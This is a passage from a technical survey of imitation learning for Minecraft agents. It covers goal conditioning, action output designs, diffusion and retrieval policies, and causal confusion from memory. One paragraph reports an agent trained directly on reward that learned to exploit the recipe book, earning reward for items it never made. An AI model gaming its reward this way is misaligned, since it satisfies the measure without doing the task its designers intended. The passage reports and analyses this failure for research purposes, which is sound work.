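| Walk on | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Jump | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Jumping is an incidental habit here, equally likely with or without the goal. The correction makes it rarer only by making digging much more likely. If the goal doesn't make any action more likely, for instance because nothing relevant is in sight, the correction has no effect and the agent jumps as often as before.

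With a well-chosen λ, STEVE-1 collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as with λ = 0. The best values were between about 5 and 7, and higher ones made the agent perform worse. Lifshitz and colleagues also report that STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt as VPT, but VPT was given no instruction to collect it. These results show that the agent follows instructions better, but they don't measure how often it jumps or looks around.

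The researchers' method of choosing goals also preserves some habits. If a player jumps all the way to a tree and then chops it, the whole approach, jumping included, becomes an example of how to get wood. Conditioning on a goal can therefore discourage wandering but has little effect on habits that people have whatever they are doing.

People can also say which of two episodes they prefer without naming the habit they dislike. *Preference Goal Tuning* (2024) uses such preferences to adjust only the numbers that represent the goal, leaving the policy unchanged. The agent then plays again with the new goal, producing new pairs of episodes to compare. Adjusting the goal improved play in both familiar and unfamiliar settings, whereas fine-tuning the whole policy on the same preferences improved play in familiar settings but often made it worse in unfamiliar ones.

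### Fine-tuning on narrower data or a reward

Fine-tuning on narrower recordings can replace one set of habits with another. After Baker and colleagues fine-tuned VPT on recordings of people building a basic house in ten minutes, it made 213 times as many crafting tables as before. It made about 40 an hour, roughly seven times as many as their hired players made in ordinary play, even though one table can be reused. The model may have spent the hour repeating the opening minutes of a house-building session.

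Rewarding an agent for the items it obtains discourages these habits more directly, because wasting time lowers its reward. Baker and colleagues first fine-tuned VPT on videos of the early game, then trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the items needed to make a diamond pickaxe. In ten-minute episodes, the final agent made an iron pickaxe over 80 per cent of the time and found diamonds almost 20 per cent of the time, compared with 57 and 15 per cent for people given the same objective. It made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 12 per cent for people. The reinforcement learning took about 14 billion ticks of play, or 1,750 times the limit in the diamond competitions.

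Even this training had to keep the agent close to human behaviour at first. Baker and colleagues penalised the agent for departing from its starting policy, and gradually reduced the penalty. Without it, the agent lost skills it would need later, such as crafting a pickaxe, while it was still learning to collect wood, and its progress stalled. Too strong a penalty kept it from improving its reward. The penalty preserves incidental habits as well as useful skills, because it does not distinguish between them.

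Reward can also teach bad habits that no human player has. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that appeared when OpenAI's researchers trained VPT directly on the reward, without first training it on early-game videos. The agent learned to click an item in the recipe book and close the menu before the crafting grid filled. The item then appeared in its inventory and earned the reward, but the agent had not made it and could not use it. Dharna and colleagues write that this trick probably kept the agent from learning even the steps that lead to a pickaxe. However, Baker and colleagues' published results show that an agent trained this way learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, which requires pickaxes, before getting stuck at smelting iron. The agent that first trained on early-game videos did not learn the trick, possibly because it was already more likely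 to craft items properly.

Some researchers avoid human recordings altogether. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) takes its demonstrations from programs that play automatically generated games. Recordings of programs can still contain idle time that needs filtering out. The Crafter programs, for example, spent half their steps on no-ops.

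## Choosing outputs when players act differently

Skilled players often take different routes to the same goal, but a cloned agent has to choose one action per tick. Some forms of policy output blend several valid strategies into an action or sequence that no player would choose, which is known as mode averaging. Other forms keep the strategies separate but lose precision or speed.

### How blending happens

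Suppose a tree stands straight ahead. Half the recorded players turn 10 degrees left to pass it and half turn 10 degrees right. The simplest output for the camera is a single number, the angle to turn, and the usual loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded angles. If the policy predicts a turn of a degrees, counting right as positive, its average loss is

½(a − 10)² + ½(a + 10)² = a² + 100

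The loss is smallest at a = 0, where it equals 100, so training teaches the agent to go straight into the trunk. A prediction of 10 degrees has a loss of 200, even though it matches what half the players did.

Letting the policy predict a spread as well as an average does not solve this. *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2023) points out that a bell curve fitted to such data is still centred on the average. In the tree example, the curve would have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and 38 per cent of the turns drawn from it would be within 5 degrees of straight ahead.

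Many teams replace the angle with categories, such as "2 degrees left" and "2 degrees right". A policy can then represent the players' disagreement exactly, with a probability of 0.5 for each side. But if the agent samples a new turn on every tick, its turns mostly cancel out. After 20 ticks, a player who keeps turning the same way is 40 degrees off centre, while the agent is about 7 degrees off on average and is 20 degrees or more off only 4 per cent of the time.

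This calculation assumes that left and right turns stay equally likely, but each turn moves the tree across the image. Players who saw the tree on their right mostly kept turning left, so a few chance turns in the same direction can be enough to make the agent keep turning that way. An agent already close to the trunk has little time for this to happen before it hits the tree.

Separate outputs for each key cause a different kind of blending, within a single tick. In an example from Baker and colleagues, half the players walk forward and attack, while the other half step left and drop the item they are holding. A policy that predicts each key separately gives all four keys a probability of 0.5. All 16 combinations are then equally likely, but players used only two of them, so the agent matches a player on only one tick in eight. On a quarter of ticks it attacks and drops its item at the same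 time. The policy's average loss is 2.77, compared with 0.69 for one that chooses between the two whole combinations, and training can't close that gap while the outputs are separate.

### Short lists of actions

In the 2019 diamond competition, Kanervisto and colleagues gave their agent ten separate outputs, which it sampled independently at each step. They reduced the mouse to three options per axis. Players in the diamond recordings moved the mouse in opposite directions almost equally often (on 7.6 and 7.7 per cent of ticks on one axis, and 6.7 and 6.9 per cent on the other), so when the image did not show which way to turn, a policy was likely to give both directions similar probabilities.

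Their agent held each choice for four ticks, so its turns cancelled out less. In the tree example, 20 ticks become five choices of 8 degrees each, and the average final angle rises from 7 degrees to 15. But the agent aims less finely, because it cannot turn by less than 8 degrees at a time. The team finished fifth, so the design was workable, but they report no comparison with a joint output.

With a joint output, the agent picks from a list of whole key combinations. Such lists grow very fast as controls are added, a problem described in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The paper's diamond interface has ten on-or-off controls and four menus with 8, 5, 8 and 3 options, which makes 983,040 combinations before counting camera movement. The winning MineRL entry in the same survey used only ten actions.

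Amiranashvili and colleagues began with 1,280 combinations of movement keys and camera turns. They removed sneaking and contradictory pairs such as forward with backward, and allowed at most three basic actions at once, which left 112 combinations. Their agent jumped constantly unless it was attacking. It turned in steps of 22.5 degrees, so it could face only 16 directions, and a trunk between two of them would never be in the centre of its view. The researchers added a little random noise to each turn to keep the agent from getting stuck.

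Another way to shorten the list is to group similar recorded actions with an algorithm. K-means clustering starts with K points, assigns every recorded action to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its actions, and repeats until the points stop moving. Each point then becomes one option for the agent. The method suited the later diamond competitions, in which each scrambled action was a list of 64 numbers. All four of the organisers' baselines in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (2021) used k-means, and so did the team NoActionWasted. *SEIHAI* (2021) first tried an algorithm that outputs continuous actions, but it performed poorly, so *SEIHAI* then sorted each of two sets of actions into 30 clusters.

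Clustering whole actions preserves the combinations of keys that players pressed. But each option is the average of a cluster, so if K is too small, left and right turns can end up in one cluster whose centre goes straight ahead. Rare actions can disappear in the same way. Crafting commands appear on only about 0.1 per cent of ticks in the diamond recordings, so they barely affect the cluster centres. For its pickaxe-crafting policies, *SEIHAI* therefore kept only the actions that changed the inventory and clustered those separately. A large K makes learning harder, because the policy has more options to learn from the same data.

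### VPT's joint output

Baker and colleagues wanted a joint output for nearly the full set of human controls: 20 keys and buttons, plus 11 possible mouse movements on each of two axes. A complete list would have 2²⁰ × 11², or about 127 million, combinations. The last layer of the network alone would need about 520 billion parameters, roughly a thousand times as many as the whole of VPT. The researchers shortened the list in three steps:

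1. They dropped combinations that have no use, such as forward with back, left with right, or two item slots at once. Opening the inventory became an action on its own. This left 3³ × 10 × 2⁴ × 11² + 1 = 522,721 combinations.
2. They replaced the 121 mouse movements in the list with a single choice between moving the mouse and leaving it still. By their formula, 3³ × 10 × 2⁴ × 2 + 1, the list then has 8,641 entries. (The paper prints 8,461, apparently a slip.)
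3. They added a second output that chooses among the 121 mouse movements, which the agent uses only if the first output says to move the mouse.

The 11 steps on each axis are narrow for small movements and wide for large ones, so the agent can place a cursor precisely in a menu and still turn quickly outdoors. In early tests this improved crafting.

The design still allows some blending. The agent makes a single choice of which keys to press and whether to move the mouse, but it chooses the direction of the mouse movement separately. If half the players step left while turning right and the other half step right while turning left, the agent can step left while turning left.

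There is little evidence that the joint output improves play. When Baker and colleagues compared it with separate outputs for each key, the two agents collected and crafted items at fairly similar rates. The clear difference was that the agent with separate outputs chose no-ops more often. Mixed-up keys may matter less in Minecraft than the example of the dropped item suggests, perhaps because players in the same situation usually press similar keys.

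### Choosing a route once

A joint output prevents blending within a tick, but the agent can still switch to a different choice on the next tick. VPT also receives past images, which can show which way the agent has begun to turn. In other designs, the output itself commits the agent to a choice for more than one tick.

One approach is action chunking, in which the policy predicts several ticks of actions at once. An agent that predicts 20 ticks and carries out all of them chooses which side of a tree to pass only once. This works only if the policy treats the chunk as a single choice. Training with squared error would average the left and right chunks into 20 ticks of walking straight ahead, and predicting separate probabilities for each tick would still produce left and right turns that cancel out. The policy also cannot list every possible chunk, because three options on one mouse axis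 over 20 ticks already make 3.5 billion sequences.

An agent in the middle of a chunk also fails to react to anything new, such as a monster or a ledge. Shorter chunks let it react sooner but make it less likely to stick to one plan. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotics, notes that robots that act while computing their next move face the related problem of deciding when new observations should replace an earlier sequence.

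Another design gives the policy a hidden choice of plan, called a latent intention and written z. The agent draws z at random, keeps it for a while, and samples each action from π(a | o, z). In the tree example, z could have two values, one for each side, and the agent would then turn the same way on all 20 ticks.

Recordings do not include players' intentions, so a second network must infer them. During training, this network receives a stretch of a recording, including what the player did next, and compresses it into z. The policy learns to predict the player's actions from the observation and z, while a penalty keeps the values of z close to a simple random distribution that the agent can draw from when it plays. Such a model is a variational autoencoder. If the penalty is too strong, z carries no information and the blending returns, but if it is too weak, the agent draws values of z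 unlike those used in training.

The nearest example in Minecraft is STEVE-1, the version of VPT that takes goals. It uses a variational autoencoder to turn a written instruction into a goal, so the same instruction can produce different goals. But *GROOT* describes STEVE-1 as suited to short tasks that can be expressed in a clip of 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds of play. A clip that short can show a player starting to turn, but not the route that follows.

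### Diffusion policies

A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and turns them into an action by removing noise in small steps. Pearce and colleagues train one as follows. They take a recorded action a and mix it with random noise z (here a noise value, not an intention):

a_τ = √ᾱ_τ · a + √(1 − ᾱ_τ) · z

The number τ sets the noise level. The noisy action is almost the recorded action when ᾱ_τ is close to 1, and almost pure noise when ᾱ_τ is close to 0. A network learns to predict the noise z from the noisy action, the observation and τ. To act, the agent starts with pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the predicted noise, adding a little fresh noise at most steps.

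The loss is again a squared error, but it no longer pulls the final action towards the average. At high noise levels, the noisy action could have come from either turn, so the network's prediction falls between them. Suppose the action then happens to land at 4 degrees right. At a lower noise level, that action is more likely to have come from a right turn, so the remaining steps move it towards 10 degrees right. Another run may end at 10 degrees left, but runs will rarely end at zero.

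Pearce and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen and in the game Counter-Strike, but not in Minecraft. In the kitchen, a robot arm learned from 566 human demonstrations of four tasks each. The Counter-Strike test was a shooting exercise, with 45,000 training examples from one expert player. The table shows how often the robot completed four tasks and the average Counter-Strike score. It leaves out several other methods and network designs.

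| Output | Kitchen: four tasks done | Counter-Strike score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69% | 17.8 |
| Separate bins for each part of the action | 34% | 14.7 |
| K-means clusters | 0% | not tested |
| K-means clusters with a learned correction | 34% | 16.8 |
| Diffusion | 77% | 19.0 |
| Diffusion with extra noise-removal steps | 88% | 24.0 |
| Human | 98% | 36.5 |

Diffusion did best in both settings, but squared error beat every method that used bins or clusters. Squared error averages players' actions, which does harm only where players disagree, whereas rounding actions or failing to coordinate joints can do harm at every step. In Counter-Strike, a better image network also helped, raising the squared-error agent's score from 6.9 to 17.8, a larger gain than diffusion gave with either network.

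Diffusion is slow because the network has to run many times for each action. The best version in Counter-Strike chose 18 actions a second, compared with 200 for a model trained with squared error, and Minecraft needs 20. Diffusion could still be used for research, because Baker and colleagues' version of Minecraft can run slower than real time. A more serious limit, which Pearce and colleagues acknowledge, is that their models generate one time step at a time and don't capture how successive actions are linked. The method can therefore pick a clear left turn on one tick and a clear right turn on the next.

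Another approach is to exaggerate the difference between predictions made with and without an observation. In a kitchen test, strong exaggeration cut the share of episodes with four completed tasks from 63 per cent to 8 per cent. This method favours actions that are unusual in general, even if most players would do something else in that situation. STEVE-1 benefits from a similar correction, but it compares predictions made with and without a goal, and the policy receives the images in both cases.

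### Copying one recorded player at a time

UniTeam, which came second in BASALT 2022, avoided blending by not training a new policy at all. Its agent looks for a similar moment in the recordings and copies what that player did next. Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset*, describe the method:

1. Run the recordings through VPT. For each tick, store the 1,024 numbers that VPT computes just before it chooses an action, called the embedding, together with the player's real action. The embedding also reflects the past, because VPT keeps a memory of the last 128 frames.
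2. When the agent plays, compute the embedding of its current situation in the same way.
3. Find the stored embedding with the smallest L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers.
4. Copy the player's action at that moment, then the action on the following tick, and so on.
5. After each tick, measure the distance between the agent's new situation and the point now reached in the recording. Search again if the distance has grown too much since the last search, or after 128 ticks (6.4 seconds).

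The agent copies each action whole from a real player, including every key pressed, and consecutive actions usually come from the same episode. If one player passed a tree on the left and another passed it on the right, the agent follows one of them instead of averaging their actions, though it may switch at the next search.

Milani and colleagues report these scores from the 2022 competition, on the scale where zero is the average entry:

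| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniTeam | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| VPT fine-tuned by cloning | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Lower-scoring human player | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |

UniTeam had the best score of any entry for finding caves and was about average on the three building tasks. One likely reason is that an agent can find a cave by many paths, while a fence or a wall depends on where each block goes. If the agent stands one step to the side of where the player stood, copying the player's key presses puts blocks in the wrong place.

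Malato and colleagues later measured how often the search agent finds a cave, and *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024) reports a similar experiment. In both experiments, the researchers gave the search agent and three sizes of VPT the same 100 of the 5,466 recordings, then tested them in 20 worlds chosen because they contained caves. An episode counted as a success if the agent stayed in a cave for more than five seconds. The researchers disabled the Escape key, so the agents did not have to recognise that they had finished.

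| Agent | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 40% | 43% |
| Small VPT, fine-tuned | 15% | 28% |
| Medium VPT, fine-tuned | 25% | 33% |
| Large VPT, fine-tuned | 30% | 24% |

The search agent came first both times, but the order of the three fine-tuned models changed, and the largest went from best to worst. Differences of ten points between these agents are therefore hard to trust. The comparison also favours search, because 100 recordings is little data for fine-tuning. Malato and colleagues saw the fine-tuned agents start by chopping trees, a behaviour left over from earlier training, and expected the full dataset to correct this. Search is quicker to set up, taking 32 minutes compared with 108 to 212 for fine-tuning.

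In one distinctive failure, the agent would sometimes face a cave, turn away at once, and return to it a few seconds later after a new search. Malato and colleagues suspect that monsters in the caves affected which recordings the agent retrieved. In one successful episode, it entered a cave after 15 seconds and died there after 30.

Its performance also depended heavily on which recordings it had. When 50 recordings gave poor results in the cave task, switching to a different 50 raised performance by 20 per cent. The 2023 paper gives the success rate with 100 recordings as 40 per cent in the main text but 90 per cent in the appendix, and does not explain the difference. The later experiment's success rate of 43 per cent supports the lower figure.

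The researchers also recorded themselves doing short tasks from MineDojo, a collection of Minecraft tests. The search agent was the only one to kill spiders and zombies. It killed the zombie in 50 to 60 per cent of episodes when given 10 to 50 recordings, but did worse with 100. It was much worse than fine-tuned VPT at collecting a log when it had few recordings, but nearly as good when it had 100.

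These experiments do not establish that the method works because the agent commits to following one player. The 2024 study repeated the cave test with a limit of 32 ticks instead of 128 and a stricter rule for searching again. The agent then had less time to follow any one player, yet it found caves just as often. Much of the method's success may come from VPT's embeddings, because they group similar scenes from different recordings and tend to separate caves from open country.

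### Retrieval with a trained network

Results from robotics suggest that copying the nearest recorded action is a poor general rule. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues, 2026) tested it on simulated walking and hopping robots, where it did far worse than ordinary cloning. The hopping robot scored 712 with copying and 2,314 with cloning. Small errors are more serious for a legged robot, which can fall if its joints are slightly wrong, than for a Minecraft character, which keeps walking if it turns a few degrees too far.

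Their own method retrieves several neighbours and corrects each one. For each neighbour, a network takes the recorded situation, the recorded action and the difference between that situation and the current one, and proposes an action. The policy then averages the proposals. With this method, the hopping robot scored 3,546. A real robot arm picked up a table leg and screwed it into the tabletop in 92 per cent of trials, compared with 44 per cent for cloning. The researchers also removed parts of the method in a block-stacking test, and found that performance depended strongly on the differences between situations and much less on the neighbours' actions.

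Averaging the proposals can bring back the tree problem if some neighbours went left and others right. Pfeifer and colleagues acknowledge that simple averaging can blur distinct actions, so they also describe a version that predicts a distribution with several peaks and samples from it. On a pushing task with several valid solutions, their method did over 20 per cent better than cloning. They have not tested either version in Minecraft. UniTeam's agent could provide a direct comparison there because both methods could search the same VPT embeddings, with UniTeam's copying a single player and theirs correcting and combining the actions of several.

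## Giving the agent memory without teaching it to repeat itself

A Minecraft player knows things that a single image does not show, such as how fast they are moving, what is behind them and which valleys they have already searched. To supply this information, researchers can give the policy earlier images or use a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from one tick to the next. In several experiments, however, agents with this extra information performed worse at the task, even though they predicted the expert's actions better.

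### Learning the wrong cause

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two policies that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first sees the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian usually keeps braking for a while, so in the recordings the light predicts well that the driver will brake in the next moment. The first policy learns to brake when the light is on. When it drives, the light comes on only after it has braked, so it never starts to brake for a pedestrian.

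This is causal confusion, in which the policy predicts the human's action from a cue that accompanies it in the recordings but does not cause it. In the causal graph, the observation and action at the previous tick, together called Z, affect every part of the current observation. The pedestrian who was there a moment ago is still there, and the brake light is on because the driver just braked. Only some parts of the current observation, such as the pedestrian, affect what the driver does next. The light doesn't, but it is correlated with braking because both depend on Z. When the policy drives, Z contains its own last action instead of the driver's, so the light no longer indicates what a good driver would do.

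To separate causes from things that merely occur alongside them, someone has to intervene. If an experimenter switches the light on by hand on an empty road, the driver does not brake, so the light is not a cause of braking. Recordings alone may not be enough to show this. De Haan and colleagues tested the problem in MountainCar, a simple game in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The expert's previous action carried 0.654 bits of information about its next one, compared with 0.377 and 0.707 bits for the two numbers that determined it. Once they took Z into account, all three carried less than 0.03 bits. A standard statistical test would then have ruled out the true causes along with the false one.

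They also trained policies with and without the expert's previous action on MountainCar, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. In the Atari games, they printed the previous action on the screen as a small number. All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. Policies trained without the previous action scored closer to the expert as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies trained with it needed many more demonstrations to score as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action scored lower even though its loss was also lower.

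In those tests, the researchers added the cue themselves, and their expert was a program. A driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues reproduce, used a more natural kind of history, the car's past positions. The policies drove in Grand Theft Auto V from an overhead view, with or without that history.

| Input | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
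|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy with the history predicted better but drove only about half as far as the one without it. The collision counts varied so much that they are weak evidence by themselves, but the other measures also suggest that the policy with the history drove worse.

### Finding the true causes by trial

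The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose has two stages. During training, they switch each input on or off at random and tell the network which ones are on. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible settings, so a single network learns a whole family of policies, including one that ignores the brake light. They then try out the settings in the game:

1. Choose a setting, play an episode with it and record the total reward.
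2. Fit a straight-line formula that predicts the reward from which inputs were on. This gives each input a weight.
3. Favour settings that switch on the inputs with high weights, and repeat.

Because the formula needs only one weight per input, the agent does not have to try every setting. On MountainCar and the hopping robot, the method found the true causes within tens of episodes. An expert can also replace the reward by labelling the situations where the policies disagree most, but this did not work on the Atari games.

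An image has no separate input for "pedestrian" or "light", so for the Atari games the researchers first trained another network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, hoping that each number would describe one feature. The method then removed the harm done by the printed action in two games and reduced it in the third. The separation matters, since results got worse when the researchers deliberately mixed the inputs in MountainCar.

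A diamond agent could in principle use this method, since the rules allowed 444 full-length practice episodes. BASALT has no reward, so people would have to judge the trial episodes. The harder problem in either competition would be dividing a Minecraft image into meaningful features, because Minecraft images vary far more than Pong screens.

### The copycat problem

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, identify the previous action as the most common misleading cue. In their example, a driver waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that repeats the driver's last action is right at every step except the one at which the driver sets off, but in a rollout it would wait forever. Even if the policy doesn't receive the last action as an input, it can often infer it by comparing two images. The copycat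 problem arises when people tend to repeat their actions and the policy can recover past actions from its input.

Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots. They hid the robots' speeds, so each policy had to infer movement from the joint positions at the current and previous steps. They also trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. On all six robots, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's, and for the hopping robot the prediction error was eight times smaller. The more predictable a clone was relative to the expert, the less reward it tended to earn. One walking robot fell because its knee stayed straight when it should have bent, and some simulated cheetahs never started to run.

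Their remedy splits the policy in two. An encoder turns the recent observations into a list of numbers, e, and a decoder chooses an action from e. A third network, the adversary, tries to guess the previous action from e, and the encoder learns to make it fail. If that were all, the encoder would also have to erase information that the decoder needs, since the previous action and the current one are often alike. The researchers therefore give the adversary the current action as well. The encoder then gains nothing by hiding what the two actions have in common, and removes only the surplus information about the previous one. They also add noise to e and penalise the encoder for every bit of information it passes on. The encoder and decoder minimise

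prediction error + λ × (information in e) − α × (adversary's error)

where λ and α set the strength of the two additions. The table shows the average reward per episode.

| Robot | One observation | Two observations | Two, with the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Half-Cheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
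| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2D | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

Adding a second observation raised the average reward on five of the six robots even without the remedy. Memory can therefore help despite the copycat problem, at least when the current observation lacks something as important as speed. A simpler remedy, which randomly blanks out parts of the earlier observation during training, did worse than ordinary cloning on five robots.

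The results also show that prediction error can be a very poor guide to reward. On Hopper, a version of the method with the adversary but no added noise had ten times the prediction error of ordinary cloning with two observations, yet earned more than twice the reward. All these robots received a short list of joint positions as input. When the policies worked from images instead, Wen and colleagues found no significant improvement, so the method is unproven for an agent that plays from the screen.

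### What copying looks like in Minecraft

Suppose a player presses or releases the forward key once every 40 ticks on average. A policy that always repeats the key's last state is right on 97.5 per cent of ticks, but it never starts or stops walking by itself.

The loss strongly rewards this habit. If the key is down half the time and the policy knows nothing else, its average loss for that key is 0.69. If it gives the last state a probability of 0.975, the loss drops to 0.12. Copying removes 83 per cent of the loss without requiring the policy to interpret the image. To remove the rest, the policy has to learn what leads players to press or release the key.

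An agent that samples from these probabilities starts and stops as often as a person does, but its timing is unrelated to what is on the screen. If it treats the attack button the same way, it has a 22 per cent chance of holding the button for the 60 ticks it takes to break a log, whether or not there is a tree in front of it.

Copying the previous action lowers the loss less when an agent makes decisions less often. If the agent chooses an action every four ticks, the key changes about once in ten decisions, and copying removes only 53 per cent of the loss.

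Minecraft's images offer many cues that could reveal what the player was just doing. These examples are illustrations, not findings:

- **Cracks on a block.** Cracks appear once a player starts to break a block. A policy that learns to attack when it sees cracks would finish a half-broken log but never begin one.
- **The item in hand.** Players often take out a pickaxe just before mining. A policy that learns to attack whenever it holds a pickaxe would swing at the air all the way to the mine.
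- **A moving view.** If the trees ahead grow larger from one image to the next, the player was probably walking forward. A policy that relies on this would stop pressing the key once a wall brought it to a halt, and might never press it again.

The first two cues are visible in a single image, so a policy without memory can still suffer from causal confusion. Hiding them would stop the policy from relying on them, but it would also remove useful information. A half-broken log is a good reason to keep attacking, and a player without a pickaxe shouldn't try to mine iron.

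### Conflicting results on memory

Minecraft teams have reported both harm and benefit from memory:

| Agent | Memory | Training | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanervisto and colleagues, 2019 | None in the final agent | Cloning | Past frames made it play worse in internal tests |
| SneakySquids, 2021 | Ten seconds of images and inventories | Cloning, starting from a language model | Smooth navigation and short bursts of crafting; third in its track |
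| WinOrGoHome, 2021 | Recurrent network | Cloning, with extra weight on important ticks | Second in the same track |
| obsidian, 2021 | Recurrent network | Imitation with practice in the game | Learned to swim; second in BASALT |
| VPT, 2022 | 128 frames | Cloning on about 70,000 hours of video | Basis for agents that could all get around the world |

Kanervisto and colleagues write in their account of the 2019 diamond competition that they saw the same harm in the Obstacle Tower Challenge, another game competition, but they give no figures for either competition. They also say that, in theory, no step towards a diamond requires memory. Their agent needed memory less than the robots did, since it received its inventory, the item in its hand and that item's wear as input.

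Shah and colleagues write that obsidian's recurrent network learned more complex behaviour than similar networks without memory, such as swimming, which requires the same action over many ticks. In the waterfall task, memory helped the agent stay nearby and end the episode after placing the water. They do not give separate scores for the versions with and without memory.

The way these agents learned may explain part of the conflict. Obsidian's agent practised in the game during training, which could have corrected any habit of standing still just because it had been standing still. De Haan and colleagues found evidence for this with another method that combines imitation with practice. On their hopping robot, the agent learned about as well with the expert's previous action in the input as without it, though it needed some 1,500 episodes. Obsidian's success therefore doesn't show that memory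 is safe for an agent that only predicts recorded actions.

SneakySquids and WinOrGoHome are better evidence, because they used cloning alone. They scored 14.35 and 22.97 in the 2021 final, according to Kanervisto and colleagues' report on the competition. The memoryless agent scored 17.9 in the 2019 final. These scores show that cloned agents with memory need not stand still, but not whether memory helped, because the two competitions had different rules and the 2021 teams had to work with scrambled observations and actions.

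WinOrGoHome also changed the loss in a way that discourages copying. It gave more weight to ticks on which the inventory or the item in hand changed a lot, when players are often about to do something new. The team made several other changes to an earlier recurrent agent, which had scored 12.79 the year before, so the improvement can't be credited to the loss weighting alone.

Another difference is what the agent remembers. WinOrGoHome gave its agent the reward earned so far, which shows how far it has progressed along the item chain but not which keys it pressed a moment ago. Voggite, third in BASALT 2022, hand-coded a similar memory. Milani and colleagues report that the team identified actions that mark a new stage, such as pouring the water, and changed the agent's action probabilities afterwards. Once the agent began to build, for instance, it became less likely to walk forward. A record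 of stages preserves facts that the current image may lack, but gives the agent little help in copying its last action. It looks like the safer choice for a team with few recordings, although none of these teams tested it against a history of frames.

VPT takes a long sequence of images as input, but not the actions. Its training set is much larger than the others in the table, so its success could come from the amount of data as much as from the design of its memory.

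### Does more data cure it?

In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained policies on more than 8,300 hours of human play from about 40 games, including Minecraft. Their main network receives the last 200 frames (ten seconds) and the player's past actions, which should make copying those actions as easy as possible. They included past actions because agents trained with them held keys down for several frames before switching, as people do. The policy relied on past actions when it had little training data, or when the main network predicted keys and mouse movements directly instead of leaving that to a small second network.

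They first studied the brake light in a toy problem. At each step, the policy learns whether there is an obstacle and whether it braked on the step before, along with three random numbers. The expert brakes exactly when there is an obstacle. The researchers then compare the two cues:

c = ln p(brake | obstacle, light off) − ln p(brake | no obstacle, light on)

A high value means the policy responds to the obstacle and not the light. The network with no hidden layers made no progress, even though it could represent the right answer. Networks with hidden layers learned it, and deeper ones learned faster.

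For the full-sized models, Yue and colleagues replaced random frames in the history with frames from other scenes of the same game but kept the recorded actions. Their causality score measures how much this changes the predicted action. A model that only copied its past actions would score zero, because it ignores the images. They trained four sizes of model, from 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on between 6 and 100 per cent of about 7,000 hours of play. Larger models and larger datasets generally gave higher scores, but this pattern did not hold on the smallest dataset, which had 30 million frames.

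That exception matters for Minecraft. The BASALT 2022 recordings contain 26 million pairs, so a team that trains from scratch on only those has about as much data as the study's smallest test used. VPT's 70,000 hours are ten times as much as the largest test used. The comparison is rough because the study's frames came from many games, but it fits the mixed results above. Teams with a few hundred hours of recordings had more reason than OpenAI to worry about adding memory.

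A high causality score does not prove that a model uses images well, because the score rises whenever images affect the action, whether or not the effect is helpful. It kept rising after models began to overfit, which means memorising their training data at the expense of new situations. Results from play only partly support the trend. In a shooting test, the largest model scored 37 and the smallest 24, but the second smallest scored 21. In a hovercraft race, the largest model took 37 seconds per lap, no faster than the second smallest. The judges who compared videos from four other games preferred the largest model. They did not know which model they were watching, but they were the researchers themselves. None of these gameplay tests used Minecraft.

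The toy problem also favours scaling because the true cause is always visible. The obstacle always predicts the right action, whereas the light fails to when an obstacle first appears and when it has just gone, so a policy can always lower its loss by relying on the obstacle instead. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this may not hold elsewhere. Cloning is not guaranteed to match the expert when the two receive different inputs and hidden factors influence the expert's actions. A Minecraft player may turn round because they hear a zombie, or walk back to a cave they saw a minute ago. If the agent has no sound and only ten seconds of memory, more recordings will teach it how often players turn round, but not when to do so.

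### A test for a suspected cue

A team can check its own agent by altering a cue and seeing whether the action changes. Take the cracks on a tree trunk:

1. Collect recorded moments at which players start, continue and stop attacking. On held-out recordings, measure the policy's accuracy separately for ticks on which a key changes. A pure copycat gets all of these wrong, however high its overall accuracy.
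2. Make a second version of each moment without the cracks, for example by rendering the recording again with blank crack textures. If the policy has memory, remove them from the earlier frames too, or it can still find the cue there.
3. Compare the probability of "attack" in the two versions. Then add cracks to a patch of grass that a player would walk past, and measure it again.
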